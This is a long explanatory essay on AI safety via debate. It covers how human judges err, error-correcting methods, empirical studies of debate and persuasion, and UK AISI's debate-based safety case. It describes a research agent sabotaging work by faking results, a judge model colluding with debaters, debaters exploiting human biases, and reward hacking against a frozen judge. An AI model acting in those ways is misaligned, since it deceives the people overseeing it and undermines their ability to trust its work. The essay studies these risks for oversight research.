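Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a single number is too simple to describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or under somebody's influence, and some people find a given task harder than others do. Some of these causes produce nearly random errors, while manipulation can push errors in a predictable direction. He wants oversight methods to model these patterns and correct for them. He suggests having AI systems research human values, including the errors people make when giving feedback about them. He acknowledges that this requires a system already aligned well enough to do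 the research honestly.

The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge?* takes a similar approach, adding a third AI system to the debate to flag sub-claims that are likely to exploit human biases. If this worked, the locations of some of the judge's errors would become known, and Irving expects other remedies to help with those. Handling the remaining errors would still require something like claim G.

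### A function that can correct itself

For some functions, mathematicians know which other questions to ask to get around a systematic error. A function $g$ is *linear* if $g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y)$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. In 1993, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published a method that recovers the value of a linear function at any input from a copy that is wrong at a few unknown inputs.

Take the function $g(x) = 7x$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. Suppose the judge computes it correctly except at 20, where the right answer is 39 and the judge says 12. Asking again about 20 won't help, so the verifier picks a random number, say 63, and asks about 63 and about $20 - 63 = 58$. The judge answers 37 and 2, which add up to 39.

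In general, the verifier picks a random $y$ and computes

$$O(y) + O(x - y).$$

If both answers are right, their sum is $g(x)$. The lecture notes *Randomness and Computation* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) give a short proof that this usually works. Because $y$ is uniformly random, so is $x - y$. If the judge is wrong on 1% of inputs, each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. This holds for every $x$, including those the judge gets wrong. In the example, the method fails only if $y$ is 20 or 0, which are 2 of the 101 possible values.

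Repeating the method with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes failure much rarer. With nine pairs, a majority go wrong less than once in two million attempts. Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions, and an adversary has picked all of them from the 1% that the judge gets wrong. If the intended answers form a linear function, the verifier can replace each question with nine random pairs and get all 1,000 answers right with probability above 99.9%.

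Bob's overwriting is almost harmless here too. Alice can support her value for $g(x)$ with any of 101 pairs, and Bob can spoil at most two of them if he may overwrite only one answer.

The method uses two properties of linear functions. First, every question splits into two questions, each uniformly random by itself, so the choice of $\mu$ is no longer a problem and nobody can steer the verifier towards the judge's mistakes. Second, an exact rule combines the two answers into the answer the verifier wanted. According to the survey *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, Lipton found a similar method for low-degree polynomials, and researchers later recognised such methods as a way to decode error-correcting codes. These codes spread each piece of information over many places, so that damage to a few of them doesn't destroy it.

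Linearity also partly answers Wei Dai's question about measuring $\varepsilon$. The verifier can pick random $x$ and $y$ and check whether $O(x) + O(y) = O(x + y)$ without knowing any correct answers. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong state a theorem that if a fraction $\delta$ of these checks fail, and $\delta$ is below 2/9, the judge agrees with *some* linear function on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. For the judge who is wrong only at 20, about 3% of checks fail, so the verifier learns that the error rate is at most about 3%. They also describe a function that fails exactly 2/9 of the checks even though no linear function matches it on more than a third of its inputs, so the 2/9 limit is needed.

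But the linear function the test finds may not be the intended one. A judge who computes $8x$ instead of $7x$ passes every check and is wrong about every number except 0. The correction method would then recover $8x$.

Nobody knows of a comparable structure in human judgement. To correct an answer to "does this study have a clear flaw?", the verifier would need other questions that look random and whose answers together settle this one. Most random strings of words aren't questions. Rephrasing the question or asking about part of the study produces a closely related one, so a judge who misunderstands take-home exams will probably make the same mistake again. People's answers do obey some rules. For example, somebody who thinks one trial was longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, should also think the first was longer than the third. A violation of such a rule shows that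 at least one answer is wrong, but not which one, and mistakes that are consistent with each other don't violate the rule.

Correcting the judge's errors is impossible without assuming some structure in the intended answers. If those answers could be any function, the judge's answers to other questions don't determine whether the answer to a given question should be "yes" or "no". Irving's protocol therefore only prevents claims that depend on too few answers from being accepted. The lower bound of Li and colleagues likewise applies only if we assume no structure in the judge's answers.

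*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes, in a setting where a person questions a single model and decides whether to accept its answer. The person carries out a check in each round and may do it incorrectly. The guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly, and each application has to supply both limits. Since they apply to each round, the protocol doesn't need a $\mu$ to specify which questions count. But a 1% limit on the person's mistakes then has to hold even in a round where a dishonest model has steered the person towards something that people usually get wrong. In the debates that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined, no particular way of reasoning protected human judges from the biases the debaters exploited.

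## What happens when debaters can influence the judge?

The judge who thinks 91 is prime was wrong before the debate began. Real debaters might also cause mistakes, for example by burying a weak point in jargon or telling a frightening story. How this affects the theorems depends on how much of the debate the judge reads.

### Rhetoric as part of the function

In the 2018 model, the judge reads the whole exchange, so $H$ takes every statement as input. If a frightening story makes the judge rule for Bob, then $H$ outputs a win for Bob on that transcript. An easily swayed judge is still a function from transcripts to verdicts, so optimal play still decides $D(H)$, the set of questions on which Alice can force a win, although persuasion affects which questions are in that set.

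Suppose Alice argues that a medicine is safe, Bob argues that it isn't, and the judge follows the evidence except where a trick works. The table shows three invented tricks and what each would do if both debaters were equally skilled.

| Trick that sways the judge | Optimal play | Medicines in $D(H)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon, which either side can use and which cancels out if both do | Both use it, and the evidence decides | The safe ones |
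| A frightening story about side effects, which helps only Bob | Bob tells it every time | None |
| An emotional last statement, which works for whoever speaks last | The last speaker makes one | All if Alice speaks last, none if Bob does |

Persuasive skill is harmless in the first row, but it does harm when a trick favours one answer or one position in the speaking order.

A judge's existing opinions can have the same effect as a one-sided trick. *Belief bias* is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues ask whether Bob could ever win if Alice opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. If no argument would change the judge's mind, that falsehood is in $D(H)$. A biased judge can be consistent, so belief bias doesn't violate any assumption the theorem makes about $H$.

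Irving and colleagues expect optimal debaters to try to change the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. They cite psychologists who partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness, which suggests that a developer could select better judges. They also cite an experiment in which strong negative emotions weakened belief bias. If that result holds up, a frightening story might help some judges reason better.

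Human judges may also depart from the rules of debate after reading the whole exchange. Under those rules, a debater wins by exposing one misleading argument. Suppose Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading. Irving and colleagues worry that the judge will still believe the moving one, and suggest giving judges explicit instructions about this.

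### One question without the speeches

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge never reads the speeches. The verifier asks the judge at most one question, about a step that Bob disputes, so the judge sees a frightening story only if the judging procedure $M$ includes it in that question. The debaters can influence the judge only through which question is asked and how it is worded.

$M$ determines the form of each question, and Bob can object if Alice misquotes something. But a question about a contract passage has to include the passage, so if a language model drafted the contract, the judge will read text that the model wrote.

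If the judge's answers are fixed, the choice of question can't change who wins, because an honest Alice has already predicted every answer. The choice matters when the answer also depends on the circumstances in which the judge is asked. For example, a reviewer who has just read three fraudulent studies may see a "clear flaw" in a fourth that they would have passed the day before.

Doubly-efficient debate therefore excludes most rhetoric, but unlike the 2018 model, it assumes that the judge's answer depends only on the question. When people correct their answers after reading a debate, this supports the 2018 design, but it also shows that their answers depend on what they have just read.

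A direct test of the doubly-efficient design would have people answer the same narrow question with and without seeing the surrounding dispute. In the human studies described below, participants always judge a whole claim, so the results are only indirect evidence about narrow questions. No participant answers the same question twice with nothing in between, so the studies also don't measure how often people contradict themselves without any influence.

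### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In the 2018 paper's only experiment, Irving and colleagues used a judge that couldn't be flattered. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

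Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels and froze it before the debates. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge during the search. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
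|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar name its digit in advance accounted for most of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. The doubly-efficient protocol similarly requires Alice to write out her whole transcript before Bob picks a step.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. In debates, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so an honest debater couldn't refute an "8" by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

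This judge met every assumption in the theory except correctness. It gave the same answer each time, it responded only to the pixels, and the debaters could predict it exactly. Even so, near-optimal debaters found its weak points, and debate misclassified about 11% of images. The experiment can't show how people would respond, because debaters couldn't tire this judge or appeal to prior beliefs.

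The order of play also affected the results. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest side won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. The judge saw only a set of pixels, with no record of who had revealed each one or when. An order effect in a debate can therefore come from the game rather than from bias in the judge.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debated whether a photo showed a cat or a dog, while a third person, who couldn't see the photo, judged. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal games, experienced players found lying extremely difficult, but the paper reports no numbers.

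### Judges who haven't read the story

Later researchers had people judge debates in words. To test whether debate helps, they needed debaters who knew more than the judge and questions with known answers, so they usually let the debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and hid it from the judge.

In the earliest of these experiments, two 2022 studies by Parrish and others, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

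In 2023, Michael and colleagues published more encouraging results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hired half of New York University's debate team and let the debaters show the judge verified quotations from the story. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael reports that judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better.

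In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and also found that debate did better. Human judges in that study reached accuracies of up to 88%, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Khan and colleagues also found that a language model judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. This bears directly on the fear that being good at debating mostly means being good at deceiving.

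But these debaters had more information than the judge, not more intelligence. The judge could have settled most questions by reading the story, and both sides could support their claims with quotations they couldn't fake. A developer supervising a much more capable system may have no such text. Michael points out that DeepMind researchers found no benefit from debate on tasks without a hidden text, although their judges were weaker language models, not people.

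### Judges who have already made up their minds

A judge who hasn't read a story has no opinion about it, but the people recruited for two later studies did have opinions about the claims under debate.

Rahman and colleagues chose 68 people from an initial 650, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged the truth of claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Each gave an answer, talked to two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The AI systems had reference sources to cite, so they again had more information than the judge.

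Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people across several formats and questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three short turns each. The debaters knew far more about the subjects than most participants, but had no hidden text.

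| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, both groups | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate came out ahead in every row. Among the sceptics, its lead over consultancy was not statistically significant ($p = 0.2$). In the study by Carro and colleagues, the improvement after debate was significant ($p = 0.028$), but that group had started below 50%. Random guessing would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%, so the 16-point gain makes the result look stronger than the final accuracy of 57.6% does.

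The COVID-19 study also shows how easily people change their minds. The next table compares judges who heard a single consultant argue against their first answer with judges who heard a debate. The ranges for debate cover judges with low, moderate and strong initial confidence.

| Judge's first answer | Changed it after a consultant argued the opposite | Changed it after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 12–20% |
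| Wrong | 75% | 33–62% |

A single AI system arguing for a falsehood persuaded half of the correct judges to change their answers. When a second system argued for the truth, at most a fifth of the correct judges in any confidence group switched. But having an opposing system also made it harder to correct mistaken judges. A single system arguing for the truth persuaded three-quarters of them, while debate corrected a third of those who were strongly confident and about three-fifths of those with little confidence. Debate seems to make judges harder to move in either direction, which brings them only a little closer to a fixed function, since many still changed their answers after the debate.

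The pattern for confident judges is consistent with belief bias. Carro and colleagues also saw larger gains among people who were less sure at the start, though the difference was not significant.

After debate, Rahman and colleagues' two groups had nearly the same accuracy, 71.1% and 69.0%, but they may have given different answers. If mainstream judges go wrong on one set of claims and sceptical judges on another, the two groups can have the same error rate and still define different accepted languages. A developer who recruited only one group would train the debaters to satisfy that group.

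Irving and colleagues suggested that it might be enough to know which questions people can't judge confidently. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. Across their debate and deliberation groups, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about 28% of answers met that threshold. The debaters in this study had nothing to gain from making the judge confident, but they would if a developer counted only confident verdicts in training.

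The researchers also tried combining several judges. When each person's vote counted in proportion to their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### When an earlier debate affects a later answer

An oracle's answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions. Carro and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though for a different purpose. After a debate about one claim, they asked some participants about another claim on the same topic. For example, a participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000.

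Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% on the second claim afterwards. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. That would help people hold true beliefs, but it would complicate the oracle model, because the judge's answer to the second question would depend on whether the judge had seen the first debate. A debater could then lose one argument on purpose to plant an idea that helps in the next.

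The evidence is weak either way. The result was not significantly better than chance, and the two claims were different, so one may have been easier. A developer could avoid the problem by using a new judge for each question, or at least by never giving one judge two questions on the same topic.

### The same facts in different words

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment on how wording affects judges. A team at Brown University generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using jargon, logical fallacies, greater length, or an early piece of information meant to anchor the judge's view. Each of 369 people read one debate and judged which suspect was guilty, with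 a small bonus for being right.

The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). It helped both the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

The 8.6 points measure the effect of rewriting one side relative to a neutral midpoint. Moving the technique from one side to the other changed the chance that a judge chose a given side by twice as much, about 17 points. At least one person in six would therefore have given a different verdict on the same case if the other side had used the technique. Most rewrites changed only the style or arrangement of the argument, although the longer speeches also included an extra reason.

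A wording effect of 8.6 percentage points would be a serious problem for the 2023 protocol for random judges. In the protocol's simplest case, an honest Alice loses if her estimate of the share of "yes" answers is off by more than a sixth of a percentage point. The wording effect is about 50 times that tolerance, so she would have to know exactly how the verifier would phrase the question.

The experiment may overstate the danger to debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so every trick tested had already worked on at least one model. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the trick. When an audience member asked Michael whether debate rewards manipulation, he said that one has to rely on the other debater to point it out, a defence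 this experiment doesn't test. Optimal debaters would both use tricks, but no version of the experiment included that, so it can't show whether the effects cancel.

It may also understate the danger, because the researchers asked a language model to imitate known techniques rather than training it to find the ones that work best on people.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, but they were less likely to choose it: they did so 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. More participants might notice the manipulation if an opponent pointed it out. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is a correlation, so instructing judges to look for physical evidence might not produce the same benefit.

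### Does it matter who speaks first?

The same experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order from differences in difficulty between the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier to judge. Separating the two explanations would require running the same story in both orders.

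By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used language models to simulate judges with assigned personas, reports a significant advantage for the second speaker. If people favour the first speaker and models favour the second, a model is a poor substitute for a human judge in this respect.

Order effects are easier to deal with than most biases, because a developer knows where they come from. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round simultaneously and produced a second version of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order. If judges rule for whoever speaks first, two judges who see opposite orders will disagree, and the developer will know not to rely on either verdict.

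### Knowing the machine's answer

A judge may be influenced without hearing any argument. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave each of 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

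The model was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants grew more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research had some value. Several said they decided to trust the AI because they had found nothing to contradict it.

Half the participants also received research suggestions from the same model, but these didn't help. Participants got 73% of questions right with the suggestions and 74% without them, about what they would have scored by copying the model every time. Experts later examined the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

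Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. But all the participants saw the model's answer, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded from the same research without it. Some questions may have been so misleading that anyone would have got them wrong.

In doubly-efficient debate, the question put to the judge should therefore leave out Alice's answer. "Does this study have a clear flaw?" is safer than "Alice found no clear flaw in this study. Is she right?" But hiding the answer may not be enough. Recchia and colleagues point out that what judges expect a trusted model to say can bias them, even if nobody tells them what it said. A reviewer who knows that an AI system wrote the contract, and that its contracts are usually good, may approve the disputed passage for that reason.

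In the study's preliminary experiment with 192 people, some participants saw a single argument for each possible answer. They got 73% right, while people who could only chat with the model got 69%, and the model alone got 75%. The study didn't test a full debate with replies.

### Can a model predict the judge?

Both debaters have to predict the judge's answers. Rahman and colleagues measured how well language models' verdicts match those of individual people, giving the models the same claims and the same kind of help that their human participants had received. After debates, the models agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time, and 66.1% of the time when they were also given that person's age, politics and views on COVID-19.

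Some of this agreement would occur even if the model contained no information about people. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree in 58% of cases, because they are often both right. The model's agreement rate was only slightly higher. In the example of the 10,000-question contract, an honest Alice needed an error rate of about one in a million.

The comparison is harsh in some ways. Nobody had trained these models on the judges' past answers, as a developer would, and judges' answers about controversial pandemic claims are probably harder to predict than their answers about whether a contract passage contains a misplaced comma. Predicting one person's answer is also harder than predicting what share of a group will give that answer.

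People and models can respond differently to the same debate format. Carro and colleagues tested both as judges. Debate made the human judges more accurate, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results for larger models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Replacing the human judge with a model during training would save a great deal of human time, but it may train the debaters to convince a judge that responds to debate differently than people do.

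### Debaters who are better at persuading than any person

Most of the debaters in these studies were following a prompt and had only the persuasive skill the model already had, but that skill is considerable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human experts included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when experts had researched their topics in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

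These were conversations with a single persuader, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They show how much one AI system can change a person's mind when nobody argues back, but not what happens when an equally persuasive system argues the other side. People who changed their minds weren't necessarily deceived, since true arguments can persuade too.

The source of the advantage may matter more for debate than its size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it to how quickly AI systems can produce large amounts of information. Coached human experts matched an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The 2018 design limits debaters to short statements, and the doubly-efficient design limits the judge to one question of $l$ bits. Both limits were meant to save the judge's time, but they may also remove much of a persuasive system's advantage.

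Training could restore some of it, because a debater rewarded for winning will learn whatever sways the judge. None of the human studies above trained debaters on its participants' verdicts, but researchers have done so with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker, frozen model judged its answers. When the model trained alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its actual performance got worse. When it trained against a critic that could attack its answers, the judge stayed reliable throughout training, and accuracy on new problems peaked higher.

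That is the best evidence so far that an opponent can protect a judge from a debater who is actively learning to fool it. But the researchers warn that, without constraints on the two players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead. Such a critic would be like the Bob who wins every time with a frightening story, except that it would have found the story by trial and error. The judge in this experiment was also frozen, and the debaters could practise on it as often as training required. People are more expensive to practise on, and they may start to recognise a trick after seeing it often enough.

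## Who checks that the judge's language is the intended one?

No theorem about debate proves that the judging procedure $M$, run with its actual judge, gives correct or safe verdicts. A developer who relies on debate has to argue for that separately, with evidence about people. In work for UK AISI in 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving sketched what the whole argument would need as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It is only a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

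### Where the judge enters the safety case

The setting is an AI company that uses a model as a research agent. Its tasks would each take a person 5 to 15 days, and they exclude value judgements. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. UK AISI rests the case for safety on four claims:

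1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers on only a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays small while the agent is in use, because the developer keeps training it through debate.
4. An agent that errs so rarely can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The judge matters most for claim 2. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares them with those of a procedure $M$ that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on each line of argument. Claim 2 requires that the agent's answers match those of $M$ up to small perturbations, and that for most tasks every slightly perturbed answer of $M$ is true. It allows for perturbations because training only gets near optimal play.

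Irving divides the safety of debate in the same way, asking whether every small perturbation of the full computation is safe and whether training for debate produces one of them. All of them must be safe because nobody chooses which one training will produce. Where people's biases make the full computation unsafe, a better protocol can partly compensate, as Irving's overwriting rule tries to do.

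### Good human input

UK AISI has a separate term for the judge's reliability, "good human input", which means that human answers, real or simulated, reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions that debates put to the judge. In the sketch, a model imitates the human judge, so the developer has to show both that people rarely make systematic errors and that the model rarely departs from what people would say. If people are wrong on 3% of the questions and the model differs from them on 2%, the model could be wrong on as many as 5%.

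The sketch proposes trial debates to check the human link. In mathematics, a developer can compare people's rulings with the right answers. Where nobody knows the right answers, the developer can at least look for known biases. The sketch acknowledges that success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is unclear how low the error rate must be. For the simulated judge, the main worry is that it misrepresents people on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the debaters. Tests might show that it lacks the skill to do so, but Buhl and her co-authors aren't sure this argument would work for a sufficiently capable judge model.

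Even a judge who answers every question correctly may not be enough. Suppose Alice supports a conclusion about final exams with two sub-claims. One is true if take-home exams count as final exams, and the other is true only if they don't. A judge who sees one sub-claim at a time, with the meaning it needs, will rightly accept both, although no single meaning of "final exam" makes both true. The judge gives every intended answer ($O = O^*$), and $M$ is still wrong. Cross-examination can expose an inconsistency like this, but prover-estimator debate, the sketch's example protocol, cannot. A milder problem is that some truths may rest on an experienced researcher's feel for a subject, with no chain of explicit arguments leading to them.

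Bad human input would cause problems well beyond claim 2. Claim 1 could still hold, but debaters who play closer to optimally would exploit the judge's mistakes more thoroughly. Claim 3 relies on further training with the same kind of judge, which would keep rewarding the same mistakes. Claim 4 needs a low error rate. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions and sabotage would take 20 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, the developer should expect one bad action per run. If the judge's blind spots raise the real rate to 5%, the expected number is 50, which is more than enough for sabotage. The sketch assumes the worst about each bad action because an agent that wanted to do harm would do it where the judge can't see it.

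The sketch's last safeguard has the same weakness. A copy of the model checks each finished paper in several debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate has an independent 50% chance of exposing a false paper, about one false paper in a thousand gets through ten debates. But if the judge shares the paper's mistake, the debates are not independent, and the paper passes all ten.

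Instability is less dangerous than a biased judge. When an argument is too sensitive to small errors, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, which is useless but safe, whereas a biased judge returns a wrong answer that looks like any other. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case and says the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

### Questions that people have never had to answer

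This assumption raises the question of whether debate is necessary. In the comments on UK AISI's post of the sketch, Charlie Steiner asked why anyone would need more than direct human supervision on questions where human input is good. One of the authors replied that debate enlarges the set of such questions. A judge can often assess a criticism they would never have thought of, and ruling on one sub-claim is probably easier than ruling on the whole question.

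Wei Dai worries that debate might lead judges, gradually or suddenly, to questions unlike any they have handled before. A judge may give a confused answer to a new kind of question, or may need a long time to think it through. A debater might also find a strange input that works on a person the way a "jailbreak" works on a language model. Wei Dai thinks philosophy is people's general method for handling unfamiliar questions, but that it is very slow and machine learning may have trouble copying it.

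One of the sketch's authors answered that the developer would keep the questions in deployment similar to those in training, and could also keep training the simulated judges. Wei Dai replied that the trouble can start during training, when real people judge the debates. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when debates produce questions too far from the ones people normally get right. But if all the questions developers most need advice on are of that kind, such a protocol would keep declining to answer, and developers would turn to a less careful method.

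Irving also suggested relying on people less. Where we understand a subject well enough to formalise part of it, people can check the specification using questions they are good at. We can then use the specification to answer many of the questions that would have gone to the judge. Wei Dai doubts this would work for philosophy. He cites two formal theories that looked good at first but proved flawed on closer examination: decision theory, which says how a rational agent should choose, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. He knows of no formalisation of a philosophical problem that has held up.

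Irving thinks those two have held up the way Newtonian physics has. Newtonian physics is wrong but works over a wide range, and its limits began to show long before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. Suppose AI systems have discovered a better theory that people can't evaluate. A debater might still be able to persuade the judge that the old theory doesn't settle the question at hand, because the question lies outside the range where anyone has tested that theory. People would then go without the better theory's answers but would avoid the old theory's mistakes. Irving adds that this is tolerable only if lacking the better theory doesn't harm us, as it might if AI systems were competing fiercely.

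The analogy with physics is weakest in identifying where a theory applies, which is the point that matters most for the judge. Physicists can state the range of a theory in energies and distances, but Wei Dai objects that nobody can formally describe where our philosophical theories are right, so the judge must also decide whether a question lies outside their range. He also thinks people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Irving considers such problems less likely to matter than Wei Dai does, and neither offered evidence that would settle the disagreement.

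Another commenter in the thread separated questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions with no fact to discover, and put ethics and decision theory in the second group. For that group, the intended answers $O^*$ don't exist until people decide what they want. The safety case leaves out value judgements, so it avoids many of these questions, but a company can't avoid such questions in everything it uses AI for.

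Another commenter doubted that good human input would be enough even on ordinary questions, since nobody has shown that the full, idealised debate finds the truth. Yet another expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". The author who replied was also unsure how this would turn out. Their main reason for hope was that a recursive debate follows one line of argument down to a single sub-claim, so one manipulative step can lose the whole debate. In an ordinary human debate, a speaker can bury that step among other claims.

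### When later work doesn't correct the mistake

The safety case deliberately uses AI research as its subject because its authors expect fewer moral and emotional biases there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which three of them wrote with Aleksandr Bowkis a year later, gives some reason to question that choice. It argues that research on making AI systems safe is full of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

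One such task is deciding how much a test proves about a model's behaviour in real use. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to questions that test honesty. Another is combining pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Ten studies that each have a 10% chance of wrongly calling a model safe would all be wrong about once in ten billion cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they all rested on the same doubtful assumption. A judge could assess every study correctly and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion by treating their errors as independent. The paper warns that debate and similar methods have no good solution to this problem.

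It gives several reasons to expect such errors to be harder to find in research by AI agents than in research by people, even if the agents don't want to deceive anyone. Agents make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for. Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Their arguments may also become too alien for people to follow.

Most sciences survive poor judgement because later work corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But a mistaken verdict that an AI system is safe may do its damage before anyone can correct it. This is a serious problem for a safety case that depends on human input, because it usually takes time to discover that experts share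 a bias.

*Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* is more hopeful. It expects AI agents to run many experiments that test and improve oversight methods, which would help with the rest of safety research. But it concedes that conceptual work will be harder to evaluate than experiments, because having people think about it is a comparatively weak check.

### A model in which the judge can be wrong

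The oracle theorems have no way to express a judge's mistake. Kovařík and Carey built their 2019 model differently. The true answer is a function $f(w)$ of the world $w$, with a value between 0 and 1, and it exists before anyone consults the judge. Both debaters see $w$ and state answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. They then take turns revealing features of the world, $N$ each, and the judge ends with a belief $b$. The first debater's payoff is

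$$|b - a_2| - |b - a_1|,$$

so each debater wants to be closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent is. The winner's answer $a$ becomes the result of the debate, and the *debate error* is $|f(w) - a|$, its distance from the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate "truth-promoting" if optimal play gives an error of zero in every possible world. The judge appears in the payoffs but not in $f$.

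Their model gives simple results when each feature is independent evidence, because the judge can then multiply the odds. Suppose a judge starts at even odds on whether caffeine helps students learn, and there are 100 studies. Three studies each multiply the odds that it helps by four, three each halve them, and the rest are irrelevant. The correct odds are $4^3 : 2^3$, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. A judge who picked six studies at random would miss all the relevant ones about two times in three. In a debate with three arguments each, both sides reveal their strongest studies, and the judge arrives at the correct probability.

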